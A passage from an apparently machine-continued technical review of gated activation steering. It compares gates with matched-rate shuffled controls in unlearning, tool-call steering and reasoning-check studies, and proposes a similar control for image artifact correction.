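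The two methods also select features differently, so the table overstates the gate's benefit. With static clamping, the new way of selecting features lowered accuracy on the biology questions by 8 percent on average. When Muhamed and colleagues used the same features for both methods, strong static clamping reduced general accuracy, while the gated version kept it above 99 percent.

The separation condition didn't hold at every threshold. The usual threshold was the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text. Raising it preserved more general accuracy but let more dangerous questions through.

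A gate can also clearly reduce accuracy on clean data. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025), the gate that removed the most knowledge of dangerous biology lowered accuracy on those questions from 58.6 to 27.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on general questions from 57.1 to 53.5 percent. The paper's main results compare the gates with the original model and a retrained one, not with the same edit applied at random.

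### Tool use with a shuffled gate

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched-rate control. The paper studies models that can call external tools, such as a search engine, but sometimes call one when none is suitable or fail to call one they need. One detector predicts unnecessary calls from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and another predicts missing calls. A controller steers the model away from calling a tool if the first detector's probability exceeds 0.7, and towards a call if only the second detector's does. It does not intervene on other prompts.

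Averaged over six models, the controller reduced the rate of unnecessary calls from 0.131 to 0.026 and raised the share of correct calls on prompts that needed a tool from 0.689 to 0.831. As a control, Ke and colleagues kept the number of interventions the same but shuffled which prompts received them. The averages were then 0.138 and 0.690, about the same as without steering. They drew only one shuffle per model, but the difference from the real gate is large.

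For one model, Qwen3-4B, they also tested ungated steering and a perfect gate that used the true labels. The table converts their rates into numbers of prompts.

| Steering | Unnecessary calls (of 177 prompts) | Correct calls (of 45 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 34 |
| Away from calls, every prompt | 1 | 23 |
| Towards calls, every prompt | 102 | 41 |
| Shuffled gate | 43 | 32 |
| Real gate, random direction | 10 | 36 |
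| Real gate | 6 | 41 |
| Perfect gate | 1 | 41 |

Ungated steering fixed one kind of error but caused more of the other. At other strengths, steering every prompt away from tools also reduced correct calls in all six models. The gate did almost as well as perfect detection. However, comparing it with ungated steering is unfair, because the gate could push some prompts towards a call and others away from one. The shuffled gate could also do both, so it is the better comparison.

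The straight-line formula predicts the shuffled result fairly well. The real gate steered about 25 percent of these prompts away from calls and 5 percent towards them. Mixing the first three rows of the table in those proportions gives 39 unnecessary calls and 32 correct ones, compared with the measured 43 and 32.

A gate can make answers worse even when it selects the inputs it was trained to select. On a second benchmark, which labels whether each question needs a tool, the real gate reduced unnecessary calls from 80 to 43 percent, while a shuffled gate reduced them only to 63 percent. But the model's accuracy fell from 80.7 to 72.9 percent with the real gate. Ke and colleagues found that the model often answered better with a tool even when the benchmark labelled it unnecessary.

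### A gate that did no better than chance

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides the clearest negative result. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often stop to check it, typically in a paragraph that starts with "Wait". Vitenko built a direction that makes the model continue with the solution instead, and added it at paragraph breaks. On a full test set of school mathematics problems, this cut the length of the text by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by between 3 and 7 points, perhaps because harder problems need more of these checks.

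The gate was meant to protect the checks that correct a mistake. A linear probe read the activation at each paragraph break and predicted whether such a check was about to start. When it predicted one, the gate withheld steering at that break and the next three. These checks are the equivalent of clean inputs, which a gate should leave alone.

For the control, Vitenko withheld steering from random blocks of four breaks. The gate left 27.8 percent of breaks unsteered and the control 28.2 percent. On 400 hard problems with four attempts each, accuracy was 86.75 percent with the gate and 87.75 percent with random skipping. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points, so the gate may have been slightly better or somewhat worse. The gate also saved less text, 20.1 percent compared with 29.5 percent for random skipping.

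Counting the checks in 200 solutions per method shows what went wrong. Here, a check is redundant if it starts with a correct answer and leaves it unchanged.

| Steering | Useful checks per solution | Redundant checks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| At every eligible break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. Although its probe had an AUC of 0.84, fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags were correct at the chosen cut-off, because useful checks followed only about 0.5 percent of paragraph breaks. The probe flagged 10 percent of breaks in ordinary solutions and 37 percent of the breaks before a useful check.

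The straight-line formula overestimates how many redundant checks remain after random skipping in this setting. If skipping 28 percent of breaks restored 28 percent of the redundant checks that steering removes, random skipping would leave about 6.9 per solution, but it leaves 2.9. The formula probably fails because steering at the other breaks still influences the text at the skipped ones. Researchers therefore have to run the random control instead of calculating its result.

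### What carries over to image artifacts

The tool-use experiment is the closest match to an image gate. Its controller makes one decision per input, before the model produces any output, and a random gate behaves roughly as the formula predicts. But like the medical image study by Pahde and colleagues, the experiment provides little evidence about artifacts whose appearance changes.

An artifact detector with the same sensitivity and flagging rate as the VERS probe would be wrong just as often if only 0.5 percent of images contained the artifact. Most image detectors should do better, though, because an artifact is already visible in the image, whereas the probe had to predict whether a check the model hadn't yet written would correct a mistake.

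The clamping results are the least applicable to image classifiers. An edit that removes dangerous knowledge only has to stop the model from answering correctly, so a crude edit works as long as it is confined to the right inputs. An image classifier has to give the right diagnosis after the correction. EfficientNet-B0 apparently collapsed to a single label for skin images with an artifact, which would count as a success by the standards of unlearning.

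### A matched-rate experiment for images

A vision study could run the missing control by shuffling the detector's flags among the test images. If there are several artifacts, each image's full set of flags should move together. The shuffled gate then removes the same sets of directions as the real one, equally often, so intervening less can't explain any difference in accuracy between them. Three skin artifacts give at most eight possible sets, including the empty one. Researchers can run the head once per set on each image, then reuse those predictions for thousands of shuffles with little extra computation.

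The test images have to include both clean images and images with the artifact, in realistic proportions or weighted to match them. If every image contains the artifact, shuffling can't show whether the detector finds artifacts, because the shuffled gate corrects as many images with the artifact as the original gate does.

Restricting the shuffle answers more specific questions:

| Flags shuffled among | What the comparison measures |
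|---|---|
| all images | whether the gate beats intervening at random |
| images with the same diagnosis | whether the detector does more than recognise the diagnosis |
| clean images only | whether false alarms fall on images that suppression harms more than average |

Shuffling the gate's decisions among images with the same diagnosis would test whether the reflection detector has only learned to recognise benign keratosis. If it has, the real gate will do no better than this shuffle, even if it does much better than a shuffle across all images.

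The experiment should also include a weaker projection applied to every image, with its strength set so that it improves accuracy on images with the artifact as much as the gate does. Some networks may lose little accuracy on clean images with a half-strength correction, and they would not need a detector.
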